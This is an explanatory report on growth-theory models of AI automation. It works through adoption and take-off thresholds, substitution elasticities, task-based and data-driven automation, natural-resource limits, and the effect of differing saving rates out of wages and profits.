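# Economic models of growth thresholds under AI automation: capability, capital ownership, saving and depreciation

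## What is a growth threshold, and what are these models made of?

A growth threshold is a value of some variable beyond which an economy's long-run behaviour changes in kind. In models of automation, the variable is usually the capability of machines. An economy below the threshold that builds more machines grows for a while and then levels off, while one above it can keep growing just by building more of them. Growth theorists have worked with such thresholds since the 1950s, and the prospect of artificial intelligence (AI) that can do most human work has revived interest in them.

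Most of the thresholds discussed here come from four recent works. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, survey what happens to growth and wages once machines can replace workers; the survey appeared in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, asks whether an overvalued AI boom can leave the economy permanently richer. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask when automation can pay for its own continuation. Nayebi (2025), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, calculates how capable AI must be before public revenue from it would cover a large transfer to citizens. All four build on the same few components, most of which are about seventy years old.

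### Output, capital and the accumulation rule

Output, Y, is what an economy produces in a year, and the models treat it as a single good. It is made from two inputs, labour and capital. Labour, L, is human work. Capital, K, is the stock of durable things, such as buildings, lorries, servers and robots, that people have made to produce other things. A production function, Y = F(K, L), gives the output from each combination of inputs.

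Most of these models also assume constant returns to scale and competitive markets. Constant returns to scale mean that doubling both capital and labour doubles output. In competitive markets, each input earns its marginal product, the extra output from one more unit of it. Together, these assumptions imply that wages and capital income add up exactly to output.

Capital differs from labour in that the economy can produce more of it. Solow (1956), in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*, built the standard account of growth on that difference. People consume part of each year's output and save the rest, the saving becomes new capital, and meanwhile some of the old capital wears out. In the year-by-year form that Nayebi uses, the accumulation rule is:

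Kₜ₊₁ = sYₜ + (1 − δ)Kₜ

Here s is the saving rate, the share of output that people save, and δ is the depreciation rate, the share of the capital stock that wears out or becomes obsolete each year. Next year's capital equals this year's saving plus whatever survives of the existing stock. (Solow's own equation has no δ, because Solow counts output after making good the wear. It has a growing labour force instead, which thins out capital per worker in much the same way.)

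For the United States, Nayebi takes s = 0.22 from World Bank figures on investment and δ = 0.056 from official data on fixed assets. Suppose that nothing else in the economy grows. Capital stops changing when saving just replaces wear, that is, when sY = δK. The capital-output ratio is then

K/Y = s/δ = 0.22/0.056 ≈ 3.9

An economy that produces 100 a year ends up with capital worth 393. Capital then stays at that level because the 22 the economy saves each year replaces the 22 it loses to depreciation. Economists call this the steady state.

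The economy also returns there after a disturbance. Suppose capital earns a third of all income, roughly the historical figure in developed countries, and the production function is the simplest one with that property, in which output rises with the cube root of capital. If the capital stock is halved to 196, output falls only to 79. Saving is then 17.5, which exceeds wear of 11, so capital grows. If the stock is instead doubled to 786, output rises only to 126. Saving is then 28, which is less than wear of 44, so capital shrinks.

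Steady technical progress lowers the ratio a little, because saving must then make capital grow with output as well as replace what depreciates. If progress occurs at rate g, the ratio becomes s/(e^g − 1 + δ). Nayebi's value of g, 1.1% a year, reduces it from 3.9 to about 3.3.

### Why growth from capital alone normally stops

In the doubling example, twice the capital meant twice the wear but only 26% more output. The reason is diminishing returns, as a second excavator for the same driver adds less than the first did. As long as the workforce is fixed and returns to capital keep falling towards zero, wear eventually catches up with saving.

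A higher saving rate delays the point at which growth stops but does not prevent it. If the economy above doubled its saving rate to 0.44, its capital-output ratio would settle at 7.9, its output would level off 41% higher, and growth would then return to zero. In this framework, lasting growth per person has to come from technology that makes workers more productive. Trammell and Korinek say this technology has improved by about 2% a year in the developed world since the Industrial Revolution.

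Solow noted that the single stable steady state depends on the shape of the production function, and he drew other shapes. One has three steady states, of which the lowest and highest are stable and the middle one is unstable. An economy that starts with slightly less capital per worker than the middle steady state falls to the lowest, and one that starts with slightly more rises to the highest. Another shape has no steady state, because the economy is so productive and saves so much that capital per worker rises without limit. Caballero's model has the first structure, and models in the literature on self-replicating machines have the second.

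### How easily machines replace workers

Which shape applies depends largely on the elasticity of substitution, σ. This is the percentage by which firms raise the ratio of machines to workers when the cost of using machines falls by 1% relative to wages. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, since people wouldn't buy extra left shoes even at a discount, while two brands of identical screws have infinite elasticity. Economists call inputs gross complements when σ is below 1 and gross substitutes when it is above 1.

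The usual way to build σ into a model is the CES production function, for "constant elasticity of substitution":

Y = ((AK)^ρ + (BL)^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

A and B measure the productivity of capital and labour respectively. The parameter ρ expresses σ on a more convenient scale, on which it is negative for complements, positive for substitutes and 1 for perfect substitutes. When σ = 1, the function takes the Cobb-Douglas form, Y = (AK)^α(BL)^(1−α), where α is a constant between 0 and 1.

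The function also determines how income is divided between workers and the owners of capital. Capital's share, the fraction of output that goes to the owners of capital, equals (AK/Y)^ρ, or α in the Cobb-Douglas case, and workers receive the rest. The table shows an economy in which capital's share starts at one third and capital is multiplied by ten and then by a hundred, while labour and technology stay fixed.

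| σ | Output with 10× capital | Capital's share | Output with 100× capital | Capital's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 1.7× | 13% | 2.0× | 4% |
| 1 | 2.2× | 33% | 4.6× | 33% |
| 2 | 3.0× | 61% | 16× | 83% |
| Infinite | 4.0× | 83% | 34× | 98% |

At σ = 0.66, no amount of capital can raise output beyond 2.2 times its starting level, because workers are the bottleneck. Machines become so abundant relative to workers that the owners' share of income collapses. At σ = 2, output per unit of capital still falls, but only towards 11% of its starting value. If saving per unit of capital at that level exceeds depreciation, growth does not stop.

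So a σ above 1 makes endless growth possible but doesn't guarantee it. Solow showed in 1956 that when σ = 2, capital per worker rises forever if the economy saves and produces enough, and levels off otherwise. This is easy to miss in the later literature. For example, Trammell and Korinek's longer guide for readers outside economics, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2020), mostly leaves out depreciation for simplicity. With a constant workforce, any σ above 1 is then enough for endless growth, whereas including depreciation introduces a threshold.

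According to Trammell and Korinek, most evidence puts σ between capital and labour as a whole at or below 1 today. Nayebi adopts 0.66 from a review of US estimates. A take-off driven by capital therefore needs a different kind of machine from those the estimates cover. Trammell and Korinek define transformative AI as AI that makes capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own.

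The extreme case is perfect substitution, Y = AK + BL, where A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Because machines can make more machines, labour is no longer a bottleneck. The workers' share of income falls towards zero, although in this simplest version the wage stays the same.

The split of income between capital and labor also affects growth, because people may save different fractions of each. Let s_K be the saving rate out of capital income and s_L the rate out of wages. If s_K is 40%, s_L is 13%, and capital receives a third of income, the economy's overall saving rate, s, is 22%. If capital's share rose, s would rise too, even if s_K and s_L stayed the same.

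### Automation task by task

A single elasticity of substitution (σ) between capital and labour doesn't show that firms automate some tasks and leave others to people. Task-based models represent this by dividing production into many tasks, each of which can be done by a worker or, once someone has invented it, a machine. *Automation and Unemployment* (Nakamura and Zeira, 2018) traces the idea to David Champernowne in 1961. Joseph Zeira's *Workers, machines, and economic growth* (1998) placed it in a full model of a growing economy.

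Later models build on two results from that paper. First, firms adopt a machine only where wages are high enough to make it cheaper than labour, so an invention may go unused in a poor country for decades. Second, when firms do adopt machines, wages rise in the remaining tasks because workers there have more capital to work with, and these higher wages make the next machine worth buying. In *Machines as Engines of Growth*, Zeira derives a threshold from the same feedback. Industrialisation takes off only if the economy is productive enough to begin with. Nakamura and Zeira point out that the 1998 model implies that labour's share goes to zero in the long run and that accumulated inputs account for all growth, neither of which fits the historical record. They address this by adding a steady supply of new tasks for people.

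The arithmetic of a simple version contains a surprise. Let β be the share of tasks that machines can do, and let there be enough capital for machines to do all of them. Trammell and Korinek spread capital evenly over the automated tasks and labour evenly over the others, which gives

Y = (β(K/β)^ρ + (1 − β)(L/(1 − β))^ρ)^(1/ρ)

This is the CES function again, with A and B now depending on β. When tasks are complements (ρ below zero), a rise in β lowers A and raises B. Automating more tasks is equivalent to making workers more productive and capital less so, because the same workers are concentrated on fewer tasks, which were the bottleneck, while the same capital is spread over more tasks. The equivalence lasts only while some tasks remain for people and capital keeps up with automation. If β reaches 1, machines can do every task and the economy returns to the case of perfect substitution.

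### Five thresholds

With these parts in hand it is possible to separate five quantities that the literature calls, or treats as, thresholds.

- The adoption threshold, m*, is the machine productivity at which it first pays to use machines in place of workers.
- The take-off threshold, m**, is the machine productivity above which accumulating capital sustains growth by itself, without further technical progress.
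- The self-financing threshold, which Edhan and Hellman call breakaway, is the point at which saving from capital and artificial labour covers the cost of continuing automation without workers' saving.
- The minimum installed stock, K_M in Caballero's model, is the quantity of capital beyond which a high-capital economy can sustain itself.
- The transfer threshold, γ*, is the AI capability at which public revenue from capital income covers a chosen transfer, for which Nayebi uses a basic income costing 11% of GDP.

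An economy can pass one of these thresholds and remain short of another. For example, robots may be cheaper than workers but produce too little for saving out of their output to replace them as they wear out. Firms then adopt robots, but growth still levels off. Edhan and Hellman stress that breakaway is a condition on saving and investment, not a particular level of technology. In their model, an almost fully automated economy may still depend on workers' savings, while one with plenty of human work left may no longer need them. The threshold K_M is a quantity of capital, and the technology is the same above and below it.

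The transfer threshold is a growth threshold only in a loose sense, because when capability passes γ*, what the state can afford changes but the growth path does not.

### What "capability" stands for

Capability is a different parameter in different models, which is a major source of confusion. In Trammell and Korinek, it is the amount of human labour that one unit of machine capital replaces, written m here. They describe it as roughly machine capability per unit of cost, so m rises when robots get better or cheaper. Caballero uses the same quantity, described as the AI labour that each unit of AI capital supplies, and the model's condition for first using AI is Trammell and Korinek's adoption condition in different notation. Caballero also adds a ceiling on how much AI capital the economy can deploy, to represent limits on data, power and organisation.

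Edhan and Hellman divide capability into three parts: Λ is the stock of artificial labour, β is the share of tasks it performs, and a is how much AI helps people in the tasks they keep. A smarter system raises Λ, but so does a second copy of the old one. An economy can therefore raise Λ by investment alone, but it cannot raise m that way.

Nayebi defines capability γ as the productivity of AI on tasks that machines can already do, with automation before AI set to 1 and the share of such tasks held at 42%. In the production function, γ scales up the weight on the automated tasks. Nayebi considered multiplying capital by γ instead, but rejected this because it would dampen the effect of capability when σ is below 1. The choice matters because the state taxes capital's share of income. When σ is below 1, raising γ would shrink that share if γ multiplied capital, but enlarges it in Nayebi's version.

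In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), capability instead means breadth, the growing share of cognitive work that AI automates. This is closer to β than to m or γ. None of these parameters is a score on an AI benchmark. Nayebi proposes estimating γ for each sector from productivity on a fixed basket of tasks, and treats tests of the longest tasks an AI can complete as leading indicators at best.

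The papers also use the same letters for unrelated things. Edhan and Hellman write saving rates as σ, and Caballero uses ρ for impatience. The rest of this report uses the following notation.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the papers |
|---|---|---|
| m | Human labour that one unit of machine capital replaces | θ in Trammell and Korinek, γ in Caballero |
| γ | Productivity of AI on tasks already open to automation | γ in Nayebi |
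| Λ | Stock of artificial labour | Λ in Edhan and Hellman |
| β | Share of tasks that machines can do, or already do | b in Trammell and Korinek, ᾱ in Nayebi, β in Edhan and Hellman |
| σ, ρ | Elasticity of substitution, and (σ − 1)/σ | ε and ρ in Trammell and Korinek |
| α | Exponent on capital in a Cobb-Douglas function | α in Caballero and in Edhan and Hellman |
| s, s_K, s_L | Saving rates out of total, capital and labour income | σ with a superscript, by source of income, in Edhan and Hellman |
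| δ | Depreciation rate | d in Trammell and Korinek, who use δ for impatience |
| c | Share of gross machine income that running costs absorb | c in Nayebi |
| Θ | Share of AI capital income that the state receives | Θ in Nayebi |

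## How capable must machines be for growth to sustain itself?

The adoption threshold, m\*, and the take-off threshold, m\*\*, both follow from one small model in Trammell and Korinek's survey. In that model, the owner of a piece of capital can use it in either of two ways. It can serve as equipment, like a lorry that somebody drives, or as a machine worker, like the software that drives the lorry. Production needs both equipment and work, but either people or machines can do the work. If z is the fraction of capital that serves as equipment, output is

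Y = A(zK)^α (L + m(1 − z)K)^(1−α)

Here A is the productivity of the whole economy, not of capital alone. The second bracket is the total work done by L people and (1 − z)K units of machine workers, each of which replaces m people.

### When machine workers first pay

Suppose that all capital starts out as equipment. One more unit of equipment adds αY/K to output. The same unit, used as a machine worker, adds m times what one more person would add, which is m(1 − α)Y/L. Owners therefore start to buy machine workers once

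K/L > α/((1 − α)m)

So adoption depends on both how good the machines are and how rich the economy is. Where each worker already has a lot of equipment, wages are high and more equipment earns little, so even a mediocre machine worker is worth having. Solving the condition for m gives the adoption threshold, m\* = αL/((1 − α)K).

Beyond that point, owners divide their capital so that both uses earn the same return. Since one person does the work of 1/m units of capital, the economy behaves as if it had K + L/m units of capital in all, with a fraction α in equipment and the rest at work. Output then simplifies to

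Y = A·α^α·(1 − α)^(1−α)·(m^(1−α)·K + m^(−α)·L)

This is a straight line in K, so returns to capital no longer diminish. A second excavator used to add little because it had to share a driver with the first, but now part of the new capital can go to a machine that drives it.

### When growth keeps going

At this point Trammell and Korinek leave depreciation aside and let A rise over time, so in their account rapid growth follows once owners adopt machine workers. Putting depreciation back in separates take-off from adoption. When K is large, the term in L hardly matters, and each unit of capital yields A·α^α·(1 − α)^(1−α)·m^(1−α) of output a year. People save a fraction s of that, while a fraction δ of the unit wears out. Capital can keep growing only if

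s·A·α^α·(1 − α)^(1−α)·m^(1−α) > δ

The take-off threshold m\*\* is the value of m at which the two sides are equal. Trammell and Korinek do not state this value, and the figures below are calculated from their model's equations.

This example uses the earlier economy, with s = 0.22, δ = 0.056 and α = 1/3, and sets A = 1. Labour and technology do not grow, workers and owners save the same fraction of their incomes, and machine workers cost nothing to run and last as long as other capital. Before adopting any machine workers, the economy settles at 7.79 units of capital and 1.98 units of output per worker. Adoption begins at m\* = 0.064, but take-off requires m\*\* = 0.33, about 5.2 times as much.

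These values of m depend on the units used to measure output, so they are easier to understand as prices. A machine that does one person's job costs 1/m units of output. This is 11.8 times the person's annual wage at the adoption threshold and 2.3 times the initial annual wage at the take-off threshold. For a job that pays $60,000 a year, the machine would have to cost less than about $707,000 for firms to buy it, and less than about $136,000 for growth to sustain itself.

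The two prices differ because they require different returns on capital. In the initial steady state, a year's output equals 25.5% of the capital stock, and owners receive a third of that output, a return of 8.5%. A machine worker is worth buying as soon as it earns 8.5%. To sustain growth, it must earn 25.5%, because people save only 22% of what it earns, and 22% of 25.5% is just enough to replace the 5.6% that wears out each year. The return therefore has to triple. Because machine workers need equipment too, the return rises only with m^(2/3), so m must rise by a factor of 3^1.5, or about 5.2.

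In general, m\*\*/m\* = α^(−1/(1−α)). This ratio does not depend on the saving rate, the depreciation rate or A, so with a single saving rate, a change in any of them moves both thresholds in the same proportion. The table shows what happens to the example economy at different levels of capability.

| m | Price of a machine that does one person's job, in years of the initial wage | Machine workers per person in the long run | Output in the long run |
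|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 15.1 | None | Unchanged |
| 0.1 | 7.6 | 0.2 | 4% higher, then level |
| 0.2 | 3.8 | 1.3 | 58% higher, then level |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 8.7 | 5.8 times as high, then level |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | No limit | Grows 1.7% a year |
| 1 | 0.8 | No limit | Grows 6.0% a year |
| 2 | 0.4 | No limit | Grows 12.9% a year |

At m = 0.3, just short of take-off, machine workers end up outnumbering people by almost nine to one, but saving from their combined output only just replaces the capital that wears out. The prevalence of robots alone therefore doesn't show that growth has become self-sustaining.

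Growth just above the take-off threshold is also slow. At m = 0.5 it is 1.7% a year, less than the 2% that developed countries have long had from technical progress. Growth of 30% a year would need m = 5.3, which means that a machine able to do one person's job would cost about seven weeks' wages to buy.

In this example, wages fall as machines improve. Once people and machine workers compete directly, the wage is proportional to A·m^(−α), so it is 42% below its starting level at the take-off threshold. Accumulating more capital does not raise it again, because new capital supplies competing workers as well as equipment. Trammell and Korinek note that technical progress can still raise wages, provided A grows more than α times as fast as m.

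Progress in A also lowers both thresholds over time. If output per worker grew by 2% a year and m never improved, the machines would pass the take-off threshold about 60 years after firms started to buy them. Trammell and Korinek similarly conclude that if it is possible at any cost to build machines that can do all work, rising wages will eventually make them profitable. Faster progress in AI brings the date forward, but in this model it isn't necessary.

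### The older condition

Growth theorists had a version of the take-off condition long before anyone applied it to AI. In the CES function with σ above 1, output per unit of capital never falls below A, which here is the productivity of capital alone. Growth therefore persists if

sA > δ

Solow's 1956 example, in which the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) is 2, is a special case of the condition for sustained growth. In 1989 the economist Olivier de La Grandville treated that condition as a threshold in σ. For a given saving rate and starting point, growth without technical progress may be possible if capital and labour can be substituted for each other easily enough.

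But substitutability cannot sustain growth by itself in an economy that has already reached its steady state. With capital's share at a third, output per unit of capital would still fall towards a ninth of its current level if σ became 2, and towards a third with perfect substitutes. Saving in a steady state only just covers depreciation, so it would fall short after such a drop. Capital must therefore also become more productive, by a factor of 3 for perfect substitutes, 9 for σ = 2 and 243 for σ = 1.25. When σ is only a little above 1, the threshold exists in theory but is far too high to reach in practice.

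### If some tasks still need people

A machine worker in Trammell and Korinek's model can do anything a person can. If some essential tasks still need people, there may be no value of m that produces a take-off.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, study that case. They divide production into tasks that are strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of σ = 0.3, and call the scarce ones "weak links". Suppose that machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share x of GDP, while everything else stays the same. Output then rises by a factor of

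(1/(1 − x))^(σ/(1−σ))

The gain is finite because unlimited output of some tasks only stops those tasks from holding back the rest. Software is about 2% of US GDP, so free and unlimited software would raise GDP by less than 1%. If cognitive work earns half of all labour income, or a third of GDP, automating all of it with infinite productivity would add only 18% (19% before rounding down). By the same formula, machines that were infinitely productive at tasks worth 95% of GDP would raise output to 3.6 times its original level, and output would then stop rising.

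These figures are sensitive to σ. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises a later article by Charles Jones and reports a calculation in which GDP rises by 19% when AI replaces cognitive labour worth half of all inputs. The formula gives 19% for σ = 0.2 and 35% for σ = 0.3.

The history of computing fits the weak-links account well. A desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but US income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year. Better machines helped mainly because firms kept finding new tasks for them. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if US businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, at least 87% of the productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared.

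To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop in which new ideas improve machines, machines take over more tasks, and the resulting output pays for more research. Long-run growth then depends on whether machines can do the last few tasks. If they never can, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. If machines can do every task within a finite time, output becomes proportional to capital, as in the take-off model, and growth explodes.

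In the intermediate case, people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. The outcome then depends on the strength of a feedback loop, Φ, which is the percentage by which output per person eventually rises, through new ideas and further automation, when total output rises by 1%. The growth threshold is Φ = 1. Above it, the feedback strengthens itself and growth explodes. Below it, growth settles at Φn/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth.

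Jones and Tonetti give a rough way to calculate Φ from data:

Φ ≈ (growth in people's productivity at each task + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / growth of total output

The automation rate is the percentage by which people's share of tasks shrinks each year. The estimate for US business uses 0.5% for growth in people's productivity, 1.7% for the automation rate and 3% for growth in total output, which puts Φ just below 1. An automation rate of 1.75% would reach the threshold. If the whole economy behaved like the computer industry, with an automation rate of 4%, Φ would be about 2.

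Even so, the simulated accelerations are slow. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the old trend. These results hold whether or not machines can eventually do every task, because the different cases look the same for about 75 years. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2% a year and approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. These figures come from a March 2026 draft. By May, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) presented faster versions, in which growth in the computer-industry scenario starts at 4.7% and later reaches 13%.

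The weakest part of this evidence is the automation rate. Jones and Tonetti measured it by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated them in each period, and they call the measurement "heroic". Halving the rate almost eliminates one of their main findings for US business as a whole, that machines' productivity at each task grows faster than people's. The estimated gap falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Because Φ is so close to 1, errors of that size leave it unclear which side of the threshold the economy is on.

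Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects instead that σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link, and that data series ending between 2017 and 2023 could not show this change. It predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 because it expects general-purpose robots to match a typical human worker around the end of this decade. Jones and Tonetti's full-automation case implies much the same about what happens after machines can do everything. The disagreement is about when machines will reach that point, which can't be settled with an elasticity estimated from past data.

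Bayesian Investor also suggests that industrial expansion will not need any tasks that resist automation. Trammell and Korinek discuss such a model, in which machines can build more machines without people, although people still help to produce consumer goods. Capital then grows at the rate sA − δ, where A is again the productivity of capital. If σ is below 1 in the production of consumer goods, labour still limits consumption however many machines exist. If σ is exactly 1, consumption grows at α times the growth rate of capital, and labour keeps a constant share of the income from producing consumer goods. In unfinished work, one of the two has looked for signs of such a boom in the supply chains for robots and computer equipment, and has found little so far.

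### Data as the source of capability

So far m has been a number that comes from outside the economy. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, let production itself determine how good machines are. In their model, every unit of a task that people or machines perform adds to a stock of data about that task, Dᵢ, and the productivity of capital at the task is

fᵢ·Dᵢ^η, with η between 0 and 1

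If η is 0.5, machines need four times the data to become twice as productive. The constant fᵢ reflects how easy each task is to learn. The data workers generate on the job helps train the machines that replace them.

Farboodi and colleagues first hold the amount of capital fixed and suppose that data from one task are useless for any other. Machines then take over all tasks in the long run if

σ ≤ 1/η

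where σ is again the elasticity between tasks. With η = 0.5, full automation follows for any σ up to 2. This includes the strong complements of Jones and Tonetti, and the reason is easiest to see in that case. Suppose that automation stopped while some tasks still belonged to people. Data would keep accumulating, so the productivity of machines would rise without limit. At the same time, abundant machine output would make workers scarce, and the cost of capital would fall towards zero relative to wages. Sooner or later it would pay to give machines another task, so automation cannot have stopped.

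If σ is above 1/η, automation may stall before it reaches every task. Firms then put their capital into the tasks with the most data, which generates still more data for those tasks, and people can keep doing the others indefinitely. Spillovers prevent this as long as chains of useful data connect all the tasks. Machines then eventually take over every task, whatever the values of σ and η.

Automation can take a very long time. If the capital stock is fixed, the share of tasks that people do shrinks as a power of time, which is much slower than shrinking by a constant percentage each year. In simulations with complementary tasks, automation advances by roughly the same amount each time the elapsed time grows tenfold, so it would advance about as much between years 10 and 100 as between years 1 and 10.

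Letting people save and build more capital changes the result completely. Farboodi and colleagues explain why with a simplified economy in which Y = AK and data raise A. Since A never falls, output grows at least as fast as capital accumulation makes it grow:

dY/dt ≥ (sA − δ)Y

The bracket is the take-off condition again, but Farboodi and colleagues show that A now rises as a constant power of output, so the growth rate rises as the economy grows and each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first doubling took 20 years and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into 40 years. Output thus becomes infinite at a finite date, and the model stops being a usable description some time before then.

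Unlike the earlier thresholds, this is one the economy can cross without anyone inventing a better machine. Data keep accumulating even when capital does not, so machines keep improving. Farboodi and colleagues prove that the explosion can happen even if tasks are strong complements, returns to data diminish steeply and capital wears out quickly.

They prove only that such a path exists and is consistent with households saving optimally, and they do not estimate a date. The proof also relies on favourable assumptions: data never lose their value, more data always make machines more productive, nothing apart from labour is in fixed supply, and all tasks are equally easy for machines to learn. A more general version of the model makes some tasks harder than others, but fᵢ still never falls to zero, so enough data will always make machines good at any task. This assumption rules out the permanently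 human tasks that keep growth finite in Jones and Tonetti's model. The two papers therefore disagree more about whether such tasks exist than about how growth works.

### Land, energy and other fixed inputs

Even machines that can do every job need space, materials and energy. Trammell and Korinek represent these with a single fixed input, which they call land, and combine it with everything else in Cobb-Douglas form:

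Y = A·F(K, L)^a·W^(1−a)

W is the amount of land and 1 − a is its share of income. Strictly speaking, including a fixed amount of land removes the take-off threshold. However good the machines are, output per unit of capital falls towards zero as capital accumulates on the same land, so growth must stop without technical progress.

How much land limits growth depends on its share of income. Trammell and Korinek put the share of all natural resources below 5%, with no clear upward trend. At 5%, and with machines doing almost all the work, the capital stock would have to grow about a millionfold (2^20) before output per unit of capital halved. An economy at m = 1 in the earlier table, which saves twice what it needs to replace worn-out capital, could therefore grow for a very long time before land stopped it.

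Technical progress also has a much larger effect in such an economy. Capital accumulates in line with output, so long-run growth equals the growth rate of A divided by one minus capital's share. When capital's share is a third, technical progress of 1.33% a year produces 2% growth. After full automation, capital's share would be 95%, and the same progress would produce growth of about 27%. With land in the model, growth is therefore very fast but steady rather than explosive.

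The Cobb-Douglas form may overstate how well machines can replace natural resources, however, because it implies that enough machines can make up for any shortage of land or energy. If natural resources are gross complements to everything else, output eventually hits a ceiling, and the owners of resources end up with nearly all income. Estimates of the elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs tend to be well below 1 over short periods and higher over long ones. Trammell and Korinek infer that resources may have stayed cheap only because people kept finding ways to use them more efficiently. In that case, the small share of income that goes to resources today is weak evidence that they would stay cheap in an economy that grew ten times as fast.

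Trammell and Korinek still doubt that a hard limit will constrain growth soon, because sunlight brings more than 5,000 times as much energy to the Earth's surface as humanity uses. But if energy use rose in step with output, it would grow 5,000-fold in about 146 years at 6% annual growth and in about 32 years at 30%.

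## Whose saving matters for take-off?

The thresholds calculated so far assume that people save 22% of their income, whatever its source. But households may spend nearly all of their wages while companies retain much of their profit, and automation moves income from wages to profits. If wages and capital income are saved at different rates, the adoption threshold depends on how much everyone saves, while the take-off threshold depends only on saving out of capital income.

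### Two saving rates in the take-off model

Nicholas Kaldor's 1955 theory of income distribution assumes that people save a larger fraction of profits than of wages (s_K > s_L), so the overall saving rate depends on how income is divided between the two. Kaldor took investment as given and let capital's and labour's shares adjust until saving matched it. In the models discussed here, technology determines the shares, and the shares determine how much the economy saves.

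Adding two saving rates to Trammell and Korinek's model takes only a few steps, and the formulas and figures in the rest of this subsection are calculated that way. Trammell and Korinek do not work out thresholds for two saving rates themselves.

Before anyone uses machine workers, capital receives a share α of income. The capital stock therefore stops growing when

(αs_K + (1 − α)s_L)Y = δK

When saving just covers depreciation, each unit of capital earns αY/K, which equals αδ/(αs_K + (1 − α)s_L). A machine worker is worth buying once it earns more than this. If workers save more, the economy builds up more equipment per worker, which lowers the adoption threshold m\*.

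After adoption, the return on capital, r, no longer falls as capital accumulates, and the wage stays at r/m. Workers therefore save the same amount every year. Wear grows with the capital stock, and so does the saving of its owners. However large the stock becomes, it keeps growing only if owners' saving can outpace wear without help from wages:

s_K·r > δ

Take-off thus requires a return of δ/s_K, and workers' saving has dropped out. (Edhan and Hellman's breakaway rests on a similar idea.) Since r is proportional to m^(1−α), the gap between the thresholds is

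m\*\*/m\* = [1 + (s_L/s_K)(1 − α)/α]^(1/(1−α))

With α = 1/3, the take-off threshold is 5.2 times the adoption threshold if workers and owners have the same saving rate, and 1.8 times if workers' saving rate is a quarter of owners'. If workers save nothing, the two thresholds are equal. Owners' saving then replaces all the capital that wears out, so any machine that raises their return leads to lasting growth.

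The table applies the formula to economies that all save 22% of output before adoption and have the same capital stock, wages and adoption threshold as the earlier example. The prices are again for a machine that replaces a worker earning $60,000 a year.

| Saved out of capital income | Saved out of wages | m\*\* | m\*\*/m\* | Machine price needed for take-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0% | 0.064 | 1 | $707,000 |
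| 44% | 11% | 0.12 | 1.8 | $385,000 |
| 40% | 13% | 0.14 | 2.1 | $334,000 |
| 22% | 22% | 0.33 | 5.2 | $136,000 |
| 10% | 28% | 1.09 | 17 | $42,000 |
| 0% | 33% | None | None | No price is low enough |

These economies have the same overall saving rate, yet the machine that starts a take-off in the first would have to become 17 times cheaper to start one in the fifth. The effect of a change in saving also depends on who makes it. In the 40%/13% economy, if workers raised their saving rate to 20%, m\* would fall by 25% and m\*\* would not change. If owners raised theirs to 50%, m\* would fall by 19% and m\*\* by 28%.

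In 1962 Luigi Pasinetti pointed out a gap in Kaldor's reasoning. Workers who save come to own capital and so receive profits too, which means it matters whether a saving rate applies to a type of income or a type of person. Kaldor later defended his version by arguing that companies retain part of their profits whoever holds the shares.

Suppose instead that each saving rate applies to a group of people. Pure owners live only on capital income and save a fraction s_c of it, while workers save a smaller fraction, s_w, of all their income, including dividends. In a steady state the owners' capital is constant, so r must equal δ/s_c, however much workers save. This is Pasinetti's result, and δ/s_c is also the return needed for take-off. Once the economy has settled, any machine worth buying is therefore productive enough to sustain growth. If workers' saving rate is a quarter of owners', the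 ratio of the threshold for sustained growth to the threshold for buying machines is 1 instead of 1.8, even though workers end up with two-thirds of the capital.

This holds only while s_w is below α·s_c, which is a third of the owners' rate in the example. Above that level, the pure owners' share of capital falls to zero before adoption, and the gap between the thresholds reopens, reaching 5.2 when the two groups save at the same rate.

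### When only the young save

Sachs and Kotlikoff (2012), in *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery*, study an economy like the one in the last row of the table. In their overlapping-generations model, each person lives for two periods. The young do unskilled work and save half their wages. They invest their savings in machines and skills, which provide their income when they are old. The old spend everything and leave nothing to their children. Machines and skills last only one period.

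Machines in this model do the same work as the unskilled young. Skills take the place of equipment, so the production function has the same form as Trammell and Korinek's. Welfare is the geometric mean of a generation's consumption in youth and old age. The results below come from the main simulation, in which machine productivity m rises unexpectedly from 1 to 10 in period 3.

| Period | Wage of the young | Machines | Skills | Output | Lifetime welfare of those now young |
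|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.10 | 1.13 | 1.42 | 18.1 | 5.76 |
| 2 | 5.10 | 1.13 | 1.42 | 18.1 | 11.22 |
| 3 (m rises) | 2.53 | 1.13 | 1.42 | 51.9 | 5.70 |
| 4 | 2.03 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 27.7 | 4.58 |
| 5 and after | 2.03 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 22.7 | 4.58 |

The people who are young in period 2 own the machines when they improve. Output almost triples in period 3, and these owners, by then old, receive nearly all of it. The young of period 3 compete with the better machines, so their wage halves. They still save half of it, so the economy starts period 4 with half as much capital. They also put more of their savings into machines and less into skills, which lowers the next generation's wage further. That generation saves less again, and the total stock of machines and skills settles at 40% of its original level.

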